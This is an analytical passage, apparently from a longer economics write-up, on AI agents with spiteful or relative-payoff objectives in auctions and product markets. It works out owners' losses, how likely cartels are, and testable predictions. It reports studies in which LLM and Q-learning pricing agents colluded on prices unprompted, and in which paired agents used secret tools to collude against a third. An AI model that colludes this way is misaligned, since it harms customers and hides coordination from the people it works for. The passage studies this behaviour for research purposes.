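| 5 | +17% | −67% | +11% | −44% |
| 10 | +7% | −67% | +5% | −47% |

Spite raises revenue less when there are many bidders because competition already gives the seller most of the item's value. But in a second-price auction, spite reduces bidders' profit by the same share however many bidders there are. If the second-highest value is v, the highest is on average halfway between v and 1, so a selfish winner would make an average profit of (1 − v)/2. When α = 1, the runner-up overbids by (1 − v)/3, which reduces that profit by two-thirds. For any α, the share lost is 2α/(1 + 2α).

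In a first-price auction, the share of profit that bidders lose to spite rises from a third with two bidders towards a half with very many. A seller with ten bidding agents, or a researcher who measures only revenue, might not notice that the agents had become spiteful, even though the agents' owners would be losing about half their profit or more.

### How the objective is worded

"Beat your competitors" can mean several things, and the differences matter once there are more than two agents. If an agent maximises its own profit minus the total profit of its rivals, α = 1. If it subtracts their average profit instead, α = 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of bidders. In a first-price auction, an agent that subtracts the average bids nv/(n + 1), the same as a selfish bidder facing one more competitor.

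A developer might instead tell each agent to beat one named rival. Chen and Kempe's formulas imply that this leads to the same sealed bids as subtracting rivals' average payoff, because an agent doesn't know whether its named rival is the one it is about to outbid.

An agent rewarded for finishing first, whatever the margin, bids quite differently. In a single first-price auction, any win below its own value puts it ahead, so it bids almost its full value. In a second-price auction against truthful rivals, overbidding doesn't help, because if the agent still loses, the winner pays more but remains ahead, and if the agent wins because of the overbid, it makes a loss. Truthful bidding is therefore an equilibrium, although not the only one. The table shows what these objectives would cost ten bidders.

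| Each agent's objective | Joint profit lost, first-price | Joint profit lost, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Own profit minus rivals' total | 47% | 67% |
| Own profit minus rivals' average | 9% | 18% |
| Own profit minus one named rival's | 9% | 18% |
| Finishing first, by any margin | nearly 100% | 0% if bids are truthful |

In a single sale, rewarding agents only for their rank can reverse the usual finding that spite raises revenue most in second-price auctions. If agents are ranked by their total profit over many auctions, the margin in each one matters again.

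In product markets, the wording of the agents' objective can determine whether they sell below cost. Suppose three agents choose how much to produce of something that costs 1 per unit and sells for 2 minus their total output. Selfish agents produce 0.75 in total and sell at 1.25. Agents that maximise their own profit minus their rivals' average profit produce 1 in total and sell at cost. Agents that subtract their rivals' total profit instead produce 1.5 and sell at 0.5, half the cost. Each then loses 0.25 while its rivals together lose 0.5, so its profit minus theirs is 0.25.

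### Why two relative-payoff agents can't gain from a cartel

Two agents with α = 1 play a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. A cartel that raises both profits by the same amount leaves both objectives unchanged, and a cartel that favours one agent lowers the other's objective.

Repeated interaction doesn't help these agents collude. In an ordinary cartel, a firm keeps its price high because it fears that undercutting would start a price war. An agent with α = 1 that undercuts its identical rival earns more than the rival today, and the worst the rival can do afterwards is keep their profits equal, as they would have been in the cartel. Customers should therefore pay less than they would to selfish sellers.

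In *Method and Apparatus for Preventing Oligopoly Collusion*, Lundgren (2006) patented a pay scheme based on this argument. Each manager's pay depends on the firm's profit minus a weighted average of its rivals' profits. With equal weights, these differences add up to zero across the industry, so they can't all increase at once. The economist Bengt Holmström had suggested that rank-order tournaments might also resist collusion. Lundgren objects that such tournaments are zero-sum only in income, so managers could still agree to work less. AI agents could similarly agree to compute less if their reward also subtracted the cost of computing.

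The argument may fail when α is below 1. Guigou and de Lamirande (2015), in *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes*, study two managers who set quantities repeatedly and punish any cheating by competing forever afterwards. Whether a cartel lasts depends on the managers' discount factor, the value they put on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Selfish managers can sustain the monopoly output if their discount factor is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. By the paper's formula, this threshold rises to 0.61 when both managers have α = 0.5 and 0.85 when both have α = 0.9, and it reaches 1 only at α = 1. Unequal weights make collusion easier. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.58, compared with 0.61 for two weights of 0.5.

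An agent that changes its price every day barely discounts the next day's payoff. At an interest rate of 5% a year, its daily discount factor is about 0.9999. By the same formula, two such agents could sustain a monopoly at any α up to about 0.9999. A partly relative objective would therefore do little to prevent collusion between fast, patient agents, although they would gain less from it.

### Two against a third

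With three or more agents, two can gain at the expense of another. If profits are π₁, π₂ and π₃ and all three agents have the same α, the first two have a joint utility of

(1 − α)(π₁ + π₂) − 2απ₃.

At α = 1, the two agents' own profits cancel out of their combined utility, so as a pair they care only about harming the third. If one of them wins an auction and overpays by 0.2, its utility falls by 0.2 and its partner's rises by 0.2, which leaves their combined utility unchanged. If each agent instead subtracts the average profit from its own, α is 1/2 with three agents, and the pair acts like one bidder with a spite weight of 2.

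In *Winning at Any Cost* (2021), researchers trained two learning agents to work together against a third in a repeated game. The pair learned to cooperate after about five episodes, with or without explicit communication, and earned more for roughly the next 30. In most runs the advantage then disappeared, and average rewards returned to zero. Because the agents were trained to cooperate, the result shows that learning agents can form an alliance, but not that they would do so unprompted. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), a measure of how equally four language-model agents shared their rewards fell from 0.94 to 0.67 when two of them could collude.

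### Comparison with agents that seek their own profit

Most research on pricing agents has found the opposite danger, that prices settle above the competitive level. Sellers using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action, typically captured about 70% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits when rewarded for their own profit, according to *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026). *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes later work by Fish and colleagues on whether language models also reach such prices without instructions to collude. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), pairs of GPT-4 agents produced less than the selfish equilibrium output in 300-round markets, which typically raised their profits.

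Yao and colleagues saw a similar process in a quantity-setting market between two Gemini agents. Each agent's profit per unit was 15 minus the two agents' total output. Both started at the selfish equilibrium of 5 units and earned 25 each. One cut its output to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75 and earning about 28. When the researchers made one agent's rival raise its output, the agent retaliated, then resumed cooperating once the rival lowered its output again. Cooperation weakened near the last round.

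The same market would provide a simple test of the zero-sum argument. An agent with α = 1 should produce 7.5 units whatever its rival does, so two such agents should make no profit. If two agents instructed to maximise their lead still settled at 3.75 units each, either the prediction would be wrong or the instruction would not have changed what they were pursuing.

A failure to collude would not by itself show that agents maximise relative payoff. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), a language-model agent trained by policy gradient, a method that directly adjusts the probabilities of an agent's actions, showed no collusion at any of 48 points tested, although a Q-learning program colluded in the same environment.

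Evidence on human managers also complicates the prediction. *Relative performance evaluation, sabotage, and collusion* (Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo, 2020) found that members of detected cartels were about 60% more likely than other firms to tie executives' pay to relative performance, so relative pay and collusion can coexist. Few managers are paid purely on relative profit, so this doesn't contradict the zero-sum argument. Guigou and de Lamirande cite a study in which 34% of large American firms used relative pay, and those firms tied about half of performance-based pay to it on average. Bloomfield and colleagues also find that cartel membership predicts the adoption of relative pay, but adopting relative pay doesn't predict cartel membership. They suggest that a cartel agreement stops managers from competing too aggressively, which makes relative pay safer for owners to use.

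### Agents that can infer their rivals' values

An agent that knows what an item is worth to its rival can do much more harm at no cost to itself. For example, a spiteful agent might face a truthful, selfish rival in a second-price auction with values between 0 and 1. If the rival's value is higher than its own, the spiteful agent bids just below that value and leaves the rival almost no surplus. If the rival's value is lower, the spiteful agent wins and pays the rival's bid as usual.

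| Average outcome | Both selfish | One has α = 1, doesn't know rival's value | One is spiteful, knows rival's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful agent's profit | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Selfish agent's profit | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Revenue | 0.333 | 0.458 | 0.500 |
| Total value | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.667 |

The size of α no longer matters in the last column, because a losing bid below the rival's value carries no risk. Agents with α = 0.01, α = 1 or lexicographic spite would all do the same damage. Better information also removes the misallocation, since the spiteful agent never wins by accident.

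This holds only if the rival keeps bidding truthfully, so the predicted effect of information depends on who has it. Telling one agent its rival's value should raise second-price revenue, but telling two agents with α = 1 each other's values should lower it, because the agent with the higher value then bids less.

### Who bears the loss

The agents' owners usually lose money, but who benefits depends on the market. The table compares two selfish agents with two agents with α = 1, except in the row with one spiteful agent. The lottery prize is worth 1, and the product market is the quantity-setting duopoly with no production costs. Customers' gain is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay.

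| Market | Owners' joint profit | Gain to seller or customers | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | 0.333 → 0.222 | Seller: 0.333 → 0.444 | 0.667, unchanged |
| Second-price auction | 0.333 → 0.111 | Seller: 0.333 → 0.556 | 0.667, unchanged |
| Second-price auction, one agent spiteful | 0.333 → 0.167 | Seller: 0.333 → 0.458 | 0.667 → 0.625 |
| Quantity-setting duopoly | 0.222 → 0 | Customers: 0.222 → 0.500 | 0.444 → 0.500 |
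| Lottery contest | 0.500 → 0 | None | 0.500 → 0 |

Total value falls when an item goes to the wrong bidder or when competitors waste resources. In product markets, total value rises as the price drops toward cost, then falls if the agents push the price below cost. In the example with three agents selling at half their cost, total value is 0.375, compared with 0.469 if they were selfish. Customers would do very well for as long as the agents' owners were willing to cover the losses.

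### Would owners correct such agents?

An owner who wants profit has good reason to replace an agent that sacrifices it. Bloomfield and colleagues' evidence suggests that owners take this into account. Firms often dropped relative pay after the authorities broke up their cartel, when aggressive managers could do more damage. Outside cartels, relative pay was associated with higher sales volumes and advertising spending.

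Mild spite is hard to detect from profits alone. In a second-price auction against one selfish rival, an agent with α = 0.1 lowers its owner's average profit by less than 1%. Profits vary so much between auctions that the owner would need data from more than 100,000 of them to distinguish this loss from bad luck. Comparing the agent's bids with its values would reveal the spite much sooner.

Some owners may not want to correct the agent. In the closed markets that Brandt and colleagues describe, a competitor's loss today can bring profit later, and a firm that sets quantities can gain if rivals know that it is aggressive. Owners may also tolerate rivalry that costs them money. *Competition within firms* (Bruttel and Schudy, 2017) reports on a laboratory market in which four subsidiaries of the same parent competed with one another. Parents who divided profits equally achieved nearly collusive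 results, but almost half chose a proportional rule instead.

### Budgets, exit and repeated sales

Agents can't sell below cost or overpay indefinitely, so budgets should limit the most extreme behaviour predicted. Owners may also withdraw long before they run out of money, which could eliminate the seller's gain.

Suppose that entering a second-price auction costs each owner 0.01, or 1% of the highest possible value. Nine selfish bidders can cover this cost but ten can't, and the seller earns 0.80. If all nine agents become spiteful, with α = 1, revenue rises to 0.87, but each owner's average profit falls from 0.011 to 0.004. Owners then withdraw until five are left, and revenue falls to 0.78, slightly less than when the agents were selfish. This assumes that owners decide whether to enter based on their own profit, even though their agents bid to maximise relative payoff.

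Results for a single sale may also not hold in repeated markets, where rivals can retaliate, learn to hide their values or form alliances, and agents with α below 1 can learn to cooperate. Repetition least affects the prediction that two identical agents with α = 1 won't sustain a cartel, because their game remains zero-sum however often they play it.

### What would refute the predictions

Each prediction below requires agents that have learned to pursue their objective competently.

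| Prediction | Main assumptions | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Spite takes the same share of second-price profit whatever the number of bidders | Equal α; independent, evenly spread private values | The share lost shrinks steadily as bidders are added |
| With ten bidders, subtracting the rivals' total raises bids more than subtracting their average | Agents follow the objective literally | Bids are the same under both objectives |
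| Rewarding only first place raises first-price bids almost to value | One sale; the margin doesn't count | Bids stay near the selfish equilibrium |
| Two agents with α = 1 don't sustain a cartel | Identical firms; α exactly 1 | Prices settle well above the equilibrium for α = 1 |
| Two of three relative-payoff agents combine against the other | The two can coordinate and share the gains | Agents able to coordinate never single out a rival |
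| A spiteful agent that knows it will lose bids just below its rival's value | Second-price auction; truthful rival | Its losing bids don't follow the rival's value |
| The seller's gain shrinks when owners can withdraw | Entry is costly; owners care about money | Owners leave but the whole gain remains |

Every test needs a comparison group of the same agents rewarded for their own profit, since the learning rule or the prompt can also change bids. Researchers should also check each agent against a fixed, known opponent. For example, an agent with α = 1 and a value of 0.4 should bid 0.7 against a truthful rival whose value it doesn't know. If it can't find that bid, its behaviour in a full market is only weak evidence for or against the theory.
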